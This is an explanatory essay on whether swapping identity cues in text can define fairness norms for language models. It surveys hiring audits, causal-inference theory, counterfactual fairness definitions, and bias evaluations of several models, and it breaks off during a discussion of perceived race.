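# Can swapping social identity in text specify fairness norms for language models?

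## What an identity swap is, and what it takes to set a norm with one

An identity swap is a way of testing a language model for bias. The tester takes a text about a person, replaces only the words that mark the person's social group (a name, a pronoun, a label such as "Muslim"), runs the model on both versions, and compares the outputs. This test easily becomes a norm, the swap rule, under which an identity swap must not change a model's output by more than a stated tolerance. People disagree over whether the rule can define fair behavior or only supply evidence about it.

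A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so a prompt determines a distribution over possible answers rather than a single answer. Users who want repeatable answers set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token at every step.

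Suppose an employer gives a model a job posting and an applicant's file and asks for a yes or no on whether to interview the applicant. The file names the applicant as Jamal Jones and his university as Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C. It also lists volunteer work as a weekend tutor at a community center and includes a five-sentence cover note. The swapped file changes only the name, to Greg Baker. Say the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for Jones and 0.62 for Baker. At temperature zero, it recommends interviewing both, so the swap doesn't change the decision. With ordinary sampling, it recommends Baker in about seven more runs per hundred. The swapped file still mentions Howard, which is also an identity cue, meaning a part of the text that signals group membership. The phrasing of the note may be one too.

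### From employers to models

The design is older than language models. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers written applications that match except for a signal of group membership, and count the replies. Other audits sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but critics objected that two people never match in every respect and that the actors knew the study's purpose. Written applications avoid both problems. In the best-known American example, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago Sunday newspapers.

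They based the résumés on those of real job seekers, sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool, and usually sent each employer two from each pool. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and the other a distinctively African-American name (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). They chose the names by comparing frequencies by race in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asking people in public places in Chicago what race they would guess from each name. They excluded Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many people did not associate them with that group.

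Résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 percent. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is about the same as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, but for African-American names only from 6.2 to 6.7, an increase that could be chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that they had assigned names, not race, and that some employers may have missed the name or its racial content. They decided against signaling race through membership in a minority organization because membership might convey more than race. A later audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, with more than 83,000 applications, found a smaller gap of 2.1 points, according to the review of field evidence in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues,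 2026).

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) reran this kind of audit with fourteen language models in place of the employers. Each model received a real job posting and a candidate profile and had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. The two profiles in a pair differed only in first and last name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though the evidence is weak for two of them, and four showed no reliable difference.

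### One unit, two outcomes

To state what such a gap measures, statisticians use a vocabulary that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out on the basis of Donald Rubin's work. A unit, written $u$, is the thing one acts on: a patient, a household, a plot of land. A treatment $t$ is something one does to it, always in contrast with an alternative $c$, the control. Each unit has two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u)$, the response it would show under the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$, the response it would show under the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

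$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Nobody can observe both terms for the same unit. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic program does not also spend it on the old one. An employer who received a résumé from Jamal Jones did not receive the same résumé from Greg Baker at the same moment.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used what Holland calls the statistical solution. If units get $t$ at random, the difference between the two observed averages estimates the average effect, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$. This method reveals little about any particular employer. In their data, 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback, 8.4 percent of employers favored the White names, and 3.5 percent favored the African-American ones, but no one can tell which of those employers would have decided differently if the names had been assigned differently.

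Holland's other solution, the scientific one, can take the form of testing one unit twice. It assumes that the response to $c$ does not depend on when one applies it, and that exposure to $c$ does not change the later response to $t$. These assumptions are plausible for a light switch but not for a hiring manager, who will grow suspicious on seeing the same cover note under two names. A language model is much closer to the light switch, since its parameters stay fixed between runs and a fresh session carries nothing over from the last. A tester can therefore run both files and subtract one response from the other. In another field, *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses language models to simulate data that include both potential outcomes, as a benchmark for statistical methods that normally have only one. In practice, though, companies update the models they host, and,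 as Keita and colleagues note, identical requests can return different outputs. With sampling switched on, $Y$ is a distribution, and the tester has to estimate it from repeated runs.

A harder limit concerns what the unit is. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates two counterfactuals that are easy to confuse: $X(z)$, the text that would have existed had some feature $z$ of the world been different, and $f(X(z))$, the output of a model $f$ on that text. A tester can compute $f$ for any text, but nobody can observe the file that Jamal Jones would have submitted had he grown up White, with whatever university, volunteer work and prose style that life would have brought. The swapped file is a stand-in for it, made by changing one line. Subtracting one file's output from the other's therefore gives the effect of a name on a model's output for a given file,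 and inferring the effect of race on an applicant takes further argument.

### Treatment and impact, individuals and groups

An identity swap bears mainly on disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that American employment law recognizes. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, forbids an employer to do this to "any individual". In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the Supreme Court explained "because of" with a test, "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is very nearly what an identity swap does. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, quote the passage and find the same causal idea behind audit studies and a family of algorithmic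 fairness criteria.

Disparate impact can occur even when an employer treats two matched people the same. Under the definition in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), an employer can be liable, whatever its intent, for a policy that appears neutral but disproportionately burdens a protected group and lacks a legitimate business justification. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). According to FindLaw, Black employees at a power plant challenged the company's requirement of a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests, neither of which measured the ability to learn a particular job. On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The opinion does not bind the courts, and Bloomberg Government reports that employers still face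 private suits and state enforcement.

Duke Power's diploma requirement would pass an identity swap, because an applicant without a diploma would be rejected whatever name was on the application. Likewise, a model that rejected all graduates of Howard and of every other university outside a list of thirty would give Jones and Baker the same answer.

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects be treated alike, while group fairness compares rates, such as the shares of Black and White applicants whom a model selects. The swap rule is a form of individual fairness because it applies to each pair of texts. Audits, however, usually report averages, which can hide many violations. In the data of Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The answer was yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 of them and for only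 the Black-named one in 443. The published gap of 2.12 points is the difference between those two counts, 510 pairs, as a share of the total, but 5.8 percent of pairs broke the swap rule. Every later model, including the four with no reliable gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. An employer using one of those four could truthfully report near-equal callback rates even though some applicants had lost an interview because of their name.

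### Three uses of a swap

Bertrand and Mullainathan used their swap as evidence of a wrong, namely that employers discriminate. The gap in callbacks supports that conclusion, and other facts can strengthen or weaken it. For instance, they checked whether employers might be reacting to the social class that a name suggests, and found little sign of it. An audit that covers only callbacks and distinctive names is partial evidence about hiring, but it is still useful.

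Using the swap to define fairness is far more ambitious. Under this definition, a model treats people fairly if and only if its output stays the same under the swap. This means that every change in output under a swap is unfair, and that nothing else is unfair, not even disparate impact. Mossé and colleagues, who defend a causal account of discrimination, commit themselves to a claim in only one direction, that a person suffers direct racial discrimination *only if* her race caused her worse treatment. Their claim makes the causal difference necessary for discrimination, but allows for cases where a difference exists and nobody has done wrong.

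It is easy to mistake evidence of a gap for a definition of fairness. Gao and colleagues measured gaps in both directions and concluded that a screener which systematically favors either group fails "the basic requirement of equal treatment". That is a reasonable belief about hiring, but they brought it to the audit as a premise, and counting discordant pairs could not have established it.

A developer can also use the swap as a training target, adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs on paired texts agree. The target is useful if training toward it improves the model's behavior, even if it is not a true definition of fairness. However, a model trained on one list of names may learn to treat only those names alike, and a test with the same list would then reveal little about how it treats others. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training explain why the gap reversed after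 2023, which would mean the training overshot, but their audit did not test that explanation.

### Four requirements for a norm

A norm built on identity swaps needs a well-defined swap, a reason why the outputs should be equal, a rule that covers the wrongs it is meant to cover, and a way to check compliance.

A swap is well defined when two people who apply the rule to the same file would produce the same altered file, apart from unimportant differences. This is already difficult with names, as with Maurice and Jerome, and richer cues make it harder. Keita and colleagues prepared 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, changing the name and honorific, the pronouns, an affiliation and some descriptive phrases, so that a woman might appear as a "people manager" where the man was a "technical lead". All five models they tested estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1 to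 2.8 percent. They also varied the parts separately. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive phrases accounted for the rest. The rule's author has to decide whether "technical lead" belongs to the swap or contaminates it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, doubts that any such decision could isolate race, which in her view is not a detachable feature of otherwise identical people.

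Interview decisions should stay the same when the applicant's race is swapped because, under both law and ordinary morality, race has no bearing on who deserves an interview. For many other prompts, there is no such reason. If a user asks which cancer screenings to book and the swap changes "woman" to "man", the answers should differ, and a model that followed a rule requiring equal outputs would give someone bad medical advice. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to say where it applies, and the reason for it has to hold across that whole domain.

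A clear, well-justified rule can still leave gaps in coverage. A rule that tests only name swaps can miss a filter that rejects Howard graduates or a model that marks down a cover note for its dialect. If the test covers only the interview decision, it can also miss a change in the salary estimate. A rule's author may accept a narrow rule against disparate treatment by name, but must not claim that it covers more.

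A tester checking the rule can run only some of the swaps it covers, and the result may also depend on how the tester asks the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that used applications differing only by name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction for multiple testing, but the choice between rating and ranking applicants produced effects comparable in size to the demographic ones. If a developer can choose the format after seeing the results, a pass is little evidence that the model follows the rule. The names, the question, the number of runs and the tolerance all need to be set before testing.

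How much each requirement matters depends on how the swap is used. An auditor looking for evidence can accept incomplete coverage if the swap is clear and the measurement is sound. When the swap rule is a training target, the reason for equality matters most, because training will enforce equal outputs in cases nobody has examined. Anyone who offers the rule as a definition of fairness has to meet all four requirements.

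## Writing the norm as a rule of equal output

A norm of equal output has to specify two cases to compare and how far their outputs may differ. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which gave this field much of its vocabulary, defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. The paper is about statistical predictors, such as a formula that forecasts success in law school. Researchers who applied the idea to text compared outputs before and after changing an identity word instead, and the resulting rule can give the opposite verdict.

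### The same person in another world

The definition relies on a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that compute each observed variable from its causes. The protected attribute $A$ is a trait such as race, and $X$ stands for the other observed facts about a person. $U$ stands for background factors that nobody has recorded and that none of the observed variables cause. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for every person in group $a$ with facts $x$,

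$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y\mid x,a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. Both sides are about the same person, since both take $x$ and $a$ as given. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that results when the analyst overwrites the person's group with $a'$, keeps $U$ as it was, and lets everything that depends on the group change.

Textbooks call the three steps of this calculation abduction, action and prediction. For example, suppose the file of Jamal Jones, the applicant discussed earlier, also lists twelve months of paid office work. An analyst believes that discrimination by past employers has deprived each Black applicant of six months of such work, and so writes months $= U$ for a Black applicant and months $= U + 6$ for a White one, where $U$ sums up whatever else gets people hired, such as skill and effort.

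Abduction means inferring the background factors from the file. Jones is Black and has twelve months of work, so $U = 12$. (If the equation didn't determine $U$ exactly, the analyst would get a probability distribution over $U$ instead of one number.) Action means setting Jones's race to White without changing $U$. Prediction means recomputing whatever depends on race, which gives eighteen months of work, and running the predictor on the result.

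Suppose a screener interviews anyone with at least sixteen months. It rejects Jones but would have interviewed him had he been White, so it violates the definition even though it does not use race. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor complies if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but a job application contains few of those. The employer could also comply by adding six months to every Black applicant's total before applying the cutoff, so that Jones would count as having eighteen months in both worlds.

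Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges extra for red cars therefore overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that considers both color and race can separate taste from aggression and set counterfactually fair prices, but deleting race from the data makes the prices unfair again.

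The verdict depends on the equations. If the analyst had set the effect of discrimination at three months, Jones would have had fifteen months as a White man, and the screener would have rejected him in both worlds. He would then have no complaint, though a Black applicant with fourteen months still would have one. Kusner and colleagues warn that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. For a real file, the analyst would also need equations for whether Jones would have gone to Howard, whether he would have tutored on weekends, and how he would have phrased his cover note.

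### The same text with another word

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a rule for text that needs no such equations. They studied classifiers that score online comments for toxicity, meaning how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. For each comment $x$, a generation function $\Phi(x)$ returns a set of altered comments. A classifier $f$ satisfies the rule if

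$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } x' \text{ in } \Phi(x),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. In counterfactual token fairness, the version they tested, $\Phi$ takes a fixed list of identity words and exchanges one for another wherever it occurs. They exempt asymmetric counterfactuals, which are pairs that ought to receive different scores.

Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity of 0.98, "Some people are straight" 0.02 and "Some people are Jewish" 0.28. It had learned from comments in which words like "gay" often appeared in abuse. To summarize such differences, Garg and colleagues define a gap, the average distance between a text's score and the scores of its altered versions:

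$$\text{gap}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\Phi(x)}\,|f(x)-f(x')|.$$

If the list holds only these three words, the sentence about gay people differs by 0.96 from one alternative and by 0.70 from the other, so its gap is the average, 0.83. The gap is 0.61 for "straight" and 0.48 for "Jewish", and the average over the three sentences is 0.64. On short non-toxic comments from a real forum, with 35 identity words, the baseline's average gap was 0.14.

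The gap is an average, but the rule covers every pair, so this classifier would pass on the three sentences only if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.96. A tester who looks only at final labels may miss such gaps. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) uses a flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one altered version gets a different label. Suppose a moderator removes comments that score above 0.5, and the test covers the "straight" and "Jewish" sentences plus two more, which the baseline scores at 0.46 for "Muslim" and 0.04 for "Christian". All four sentences stay up, so the flip rate is zero, but the average gap is 0.26. The classifier would therefore pass under a norm written in terms of labels, even though it scores a harmless sentence about Muslims only 0.04 below the removal threshold.

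For the interview decision, $f$ can be the probability of a "yes", which was 0.55 for Jones and 0.62 for Greg Baker. The pair passes if $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and fails if it is 0.05, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between these values. A text that contains no word on the list has no altered versions, so it passes whatever the model outputs.

The token swap also leaves Jones's twelve months of work unchanged. The screener that requires sixteen months rejects the file under either name, so the screener passes. The employer who adds six months for Black applicants fails, because the same file counts as eighteen months under Jones's name and twelve under Baker's. Under Kusner's definition, the screener fails and the employer passes, so meeting one rule doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

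A token swap measures only the direct effect of the name, with everything else on the page held fixed. Kusner's definition of counterfactual fairness covers the total effect of group membership, including any effect through the university and the work history. Path-specific versions let whoever writes the norm decide which of these routes are unacceptable. A norm might, for example, let a degree count even though race affected where the applicant studied, but forbid any influence from the name.

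Changing more words brings the token rule closer to Kusner's. Lohia swaps several at once, partly because single swaps can produce nonsense, such as a statue of Vishnu in a church. The method turns "She is going to church" into "He is going to church," "She is going to temple," and "He is going to temple." A tester could likewise replace Howard with another university when replacing Jones's name. But someone has to choose that university by guessing what life Jones would have led, which Kusner's equations were supposed to determine.

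### Equal treatment or equal rates?

Kusner's definition is about individuals, but it can have consequences for groups. Demographic parity requires a predictor to give each group the same distribution of outcomes, for instance by selecting the same percentage of Black applicants as of White applicants. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two requirements are basically equivalent. If they are right, an employer could compare interview rates across groups instead of building a causal model.

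Half of their argument starts from the assumption that the background factors $U$ are independent of the protected attribute. In the example, this means that skill and effort have the same distribution among Black and White applicants. An employer who decides on $U$ alone will then interview the same share of each. More generally, averaging Kusner's condition over everyone in a group gives

$$P(\hat{Y}=y\mid a)=P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y)=P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y)=P(\hat{Y}=y\mid a').$$

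The outer equalities hold because $U$ is independent of $A$, and the middle one comes from counterfactual fairness.

For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the background factor. They then define a new predictor that returns this factor. Overwriting a person's group does not change the factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

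Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, accepts in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that counterfactual fairness implies parity in one special case, but rejects the claim that parity implies counterfactual fairness. A counterfactually fair rule can fail to produce parity when something else links the protected attribute to the background factors. If the job advertisement reached Black candidates only through an association for top performers, $U$ would be higher on average among the Black applicants. An employer who decided on $U$ alone would then interview a larger share of them, even though each applicant would get the same answer in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

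Against the converse, Silva gives a counterexample with bell curves. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be the months of work that a person would have as a member of each group, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and correlation $\rho$. The predictor scores people by their standing within their own group:

$$\hat{Y}=\frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose Jones is one standard deviation above the Black average. If $\rho = 1$, he would also be one standard deviation above the White average had he been White, and his score would not change. If $\rho = 0.5$, his expected score as a White man is only 0.5, with a wide spread around it, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. We cannot determine $\rho$ from any data, because we never observe both $X_0$ and $X_1$ for the same person (Holland's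 Fundamental Problem).

Silva has the stronger argument about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they chose their own causal model, so they show only that a predictor with equal rates is fair under *some* model. That doesn't establish what would have happened to Jones, which depends on the causal model that is true of Jones.

The implication that Silva accepts still matters when writing the norm, because simple models without confounding are common in this literature. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in such a model of graduate admissions at Berkeley, Kusner's definition implies demographic parity, and notes that parity is misleading there because of Simpson's paradox. Women had a lower overall admission rate at Berkeley in 1973, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. This result would violate parity,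 and therefore Kusner's definition, even if every department treated men and women alike. In that case, a token swap that changed the applicant's sex but not the department would detect no unfairness. Whether it should detect any depends on whether the choice of department was itself a product of unfairness.

### What has to be equal in an answer

Garg's classifiers return one number per text, but a chatbot may return several paragraphs. A norm for chatbots therefore has to specify which property of the answer must stay the same when the identity is swapped. This can't be the exact wording, because sampling varies it from run to run even when the prompt is unchanged.

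Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, avoided this problem by asking only yes-or-no questions. Their test, DiscrimEval, covers 70 decisions, from granting parole to going on a date, and "yes" always favors the person described. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, producing 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they used names to convey race and gender.

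They recorded the model's probability $p$ of "yes", converted it to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and used a regression to estimate how far each trait moved the log odds relative to a 60-year-old white man. This shift is the discrimination score, and zero means no discrimination. On the same scale, the gap between 0.55 for Jones and 0.62 for Baker is 0.29. If Baker's probability were 0.95, the same gap in log odds would put Jones at 0.934, only 1.6 percentage points lower. A tolerance of five percentage points would forbid the first gap and allow the second, even though the second makes Jones nearly a third more likely than Baker to be refused. Whoever writes the norm has to decide whether probability or log odds better matches the harm.

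Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the prompts gave names instead of labels, and not statistically significant for Black names. So a model can violate the rule with one identity cue and nearly satisfy it with another. Tamkin and colleagues lowered the average score to about 0.15 by adding a sentence to the prompt, for instance that discrimination is illegal, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. They did not say whether a developer should remove a preference for disadvantaged groups. They described their methods as a dial and left governments, companies and others to decide where to set it.

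For longer answers, a tester could compare sentiment. If an employer asks for a paragraph on each candidate, the rule might require the two paragraphs to be equally positive. That would catch a model that is less positive about Jones than about Baker, but it would miss one that praises Jones for his warmth and Baker for his intellect.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) compares the meaning of the answers instead. Its framework, CAFFE, borrows its format from software testing. The tester specifies the prompt's purpose, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the lowest acceptable similarity between two answers. The software then generates pairs of prompts from a collection of 1,508 stereotypes. In one pair, the first prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men,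 and the second asks the same about straight men. A pair fails if its answers are less similar than the tester's minimum.

When the minimum similarity was set at 0.9, 75 percent of pairs failed for GPT-4o mini, 88 percent for Mistral-7B and 93 percent for LLaMA-2, all older, small models. These rates come from latent semantic analysis, which measures similarity by which words tend to occur together. When Parziale and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to measure similarity, no more than 6.3 percent of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed. They adopted latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures.

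That is a poor reason, since a measure that flags more pairs is better only if the extra pairs are unfair. Parziale and colleagues concede that not every difference in meaning is a fairness problem, and leave the final judgment to the tester. Their evaluation has no control in which a model answers the same prompt twice, so some failures may be ordinary variation. Others may be correct answers, since the lived experiences of gay and straight men differ. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how unfair these models are. The test format is more useful, because the tester must set a threshold before seeing the answers.

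### Whose identity changes

In all of these tests, the identity that changes belongs to someone the text mentions. But Jones might be using the chatbot himself to improve his cover note, and the chatbot might know his name from an earlier conversation. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied this situation at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. First-person fairness is fairness to the user, while third-person fairness is fairness to someone being assessed by others, such as a job applicant. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats.

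They drew on 1.1 million real prompts, had six OpenAI models answer them under different stored names, and compared the answers. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have led the user to write something different next.

They had GPT-4o rate quality on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and found no significant differences by gender or race. A norm needs some quality requirement, because useless outputs can be perfectly equal. Silva notes that a coin flip is counterfactually fair, and Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot which never responds has no name bias.

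Two answers can be equally good and still differ in a way that matters. One prompt asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A model that tends to suggest teaching projects to women and engineering projects to men reinforces a stereotype, even if all the projects are excellent. A single pair proves little, though. If the model picks either meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype by chance and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

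$$h(x)=h_F(x)-h_R(x),$$

where $h_F$ is the share of pairs for prompt $x$ that fit a harmful stereotype and $h_R$ is the share that would fit it with the names exchanged. GPT-4o judged the pairs without knowing which answer went to which user. When it did know, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

On a random sample of prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the six models, scored above 2 percent and the others scored below 1 percent. For four models, the versions from before reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards preferred answers) had rates roughly three to twelve times as high as the versions from after it. OpenAI added internal evaluations as a result of the study.

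A net rate of zero is a weaker requirement than equal output. GPT-4o mini's stories used female pronouns for the main character slightly more often when the user had a female name. The swap rule with a strict tolerance forbids this, while a norm against harmful stereotypes might not. Applying the second norm requires a judgment about what is harmful, which here came from another language model. Its ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. Race mattered more in a few tasks, including restaurant recommendations. A model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which some users may find presumptuous and others helpful.

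## Saying what the swap changes, and Holland's objection that identity is not a cause

Eloundou and colleagues changed only names but, like many testers, reported differences by gender and race. An author who wants a swap rule to keep race from affecting interview decisions should know whether race can be a cause. In the 1986 paper that set out the vocabulary of units and treatments, Holland argued that it cannot.

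### No causation without manipulation

The argument, which Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, later applied to race specifically, runs as follows:

1. A cause is something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. The experiment may be too expensive or too cruel for anyone to run.
2. An effect compares two responses of the same unit, so the unit must be able to receive either the treatment or the alternative.
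3. Race and sex are attributes, meaning properties that a unit has and not things that happen to it. An attribute can change only if the unit changes and is no longer the same unit.
4. For an attribute, therefore, one of the two responses is undefined, and so is the effect.
5. A statement that cites an attribute as a cause can only report an association between the attribute and an outcome across a population.

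This goes further than the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which concerns a response that nobody can observe. Holland denies that, for race, a second response exists at all. Suppose $A(u)$ is a person's race, with the values $b$ and $w$. For Jamal Jones, $A(u)=b$, so $Y_b(u)$ is the response he actually gets. But $A$ assigns each person only one value, so nothing corresponds to $Y_w(u)$, and the difference $Y_w(u)-Y_b(u)$ has no meaning.

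Holland illustrates the point with three explanations of why a student did well on an exam. "Because her teacher coached her" compares her result with the one she would have had without coaching. "Because she is a woman" means only that women did better on the exam than men. "Because she studied" is a hard case, since studying is voluntary, and an experimenter who stopped her from studying would be testing something else. Holland and Rubin summed up the restriction as "no causation without manipulation".

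On this reading, "the employer rejected Jones because he is Black" means that Black applicants get rejected more often than White ones. That could be true even if this employer would have rejected Jones whatever his race, so the reading leaves out Jones's complaint about what happened to him. The Supreme Court's test in *Bostock*, which changes one thing and checks the outcome, could not be applied whenever that thing is literally a person's race or sex.

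Holland still gives race a role in causal studies, because it can change the size of a treatment's effect. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose an employer hides the names on a random half of its applications, and this raises the interview rate from 20 to 26 percent for Black applicants but leaves it at 27 percent for White ones. Hiding names is the treatment, and its effect depends on race, with a gain of six points for Black applicants and none for White ones. Holland's own example used data on tests that researchers had built to change how scores were distributed among Black and White test takers.

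### Too many ways to change a person

Rubin separately required that a treatment be described well enough that each unit has one response to it. This requirement would apply even if a person could change sex or race and still be the same person. The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell* quotes him on a girl who did well on a literature test. To ask how she would have done if "converted" to a boy, we would have to say whether the conversion means surgery at birth, hormones at puberty or cross-dressing from age two. Unless all of these would lead to the same score, the question has no single answer. Part of Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption is that a treatment has no such hidden versions.

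Even variables that doctors manipulate every day can fail this requirement. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, borrows the example of total cholesterol from earlier work on causation. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. More LDL makes heart disease more likely and more HDL makes it less likely, so the effect of raising the total depends on the mix. Tolbert finds the same problem with the category "Black" in studies of income. The category includes recent Nigerian immigrants, whom immigration policy may have selected for education, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families had far less chance to build wealth. Even if someone could assign people to the category, the effect on income would depend on which of these backgrounds they received.

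### Is the obstacle only practical?

The economist James Heckman thinks Holland has confused defining a causal effect with estimating it. Hainmueller, in *Causation and Manipulation II*, quotes Heckman's complaint that defining an effect is "a purely mental act". In Heckman's view, if we can imagine Jones as a White man, we can define the effect of his race, even without an experiment to estimate it.

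This is not quite fair to Holland, who required only an experiment that is possible in principle. Heckman is right that a definition does not need actual randomization, but a mental act can also be unclear. Someone who imagines Jones as White has to imagine something specific, and Rubin's example shows that the words "had he been White" do not specify what that is.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) gives another reason to doubt that the obstacle is merely practical. It uses Dr. Seuss's *The Sneetches*, in which creatures with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that plain-bellied ones lack, and a machine can add or remove the stars. A researcher could compare how others treated a Sneetch before and after it went through the machine. But the report points out that deep racial inequality could not exist in a society with such a machine, because members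 of the disadvantaged group would use it. The difficulty of changing race helps keep a racial hierarchy in place, so a society where the experiment was easy would not have the inequality we wanted to study.

Others reject the motto itself. Clark Glymour, who published a comment on Holland's paper in 1986, later wrote a commentary with Madelyn Glymour called "Race and sex are causes". Tolbert places them among those who think race is a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. That may be right, but a tester would still have to work out what to edit.

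*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) challenges two premises of the argument, one of which is that every cause has a well-defined effect on the individual unit. Holland applied this premise consistently and denied that achievement in primary school can cause a pupil's choice of secondary school, because he found it hard to see achievement as a treatment. But a pupil's record plainly affects which schools will admit her, and Marcellesi concludes that some real causes fall outside Holland's framework. The school case is a good counterexample to the motto. A defender could answer that an experimenter might alter the grades on the pupil's transcript, but that would test the effect of the transcript rather than achievement, just as a name swap tests the effect of a name.

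The other premise is that nobody could have been of another race. Holland wrote in 2003 that, since he is White, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. Marcellesi replies that a state of affairs can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about, but also describes a hypothetical experiment. Thirty days after conception, scientists would randomly assign embryos their biological traits by genetic engineering and their surroundings by moving them between mothers. The experiment would be immoral and is impossible today, but it would break no law of nature. Marcellesi concedes that it would not assign race if race depends on who one's biological parents are.

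Even if the embryo experiment is possible, it does not help us interpret a hiring audit. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that a candidate whom an employer turned down last week is not asking whether she would have got the job after living her whole life as a member of another race. After such a life, she would probably never have applied. The embryo experiment would give Jones a different childhood, school and work history, so it is close to the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues use.

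### Changing what the employer perceives

James Greiner and Rubin (2011) moved the treatment from the applicant to the decision-maker. As Weinberger describes their proposal, the cause to study is the employer's *perception* of the applicant's race, starting from the moment the employer first perceives it. Anything that happened earlier, such as Jones's education, counts as background. Jones can stay the same person whichever race the employer perceives him to be, so both potential outcomes are well defined.

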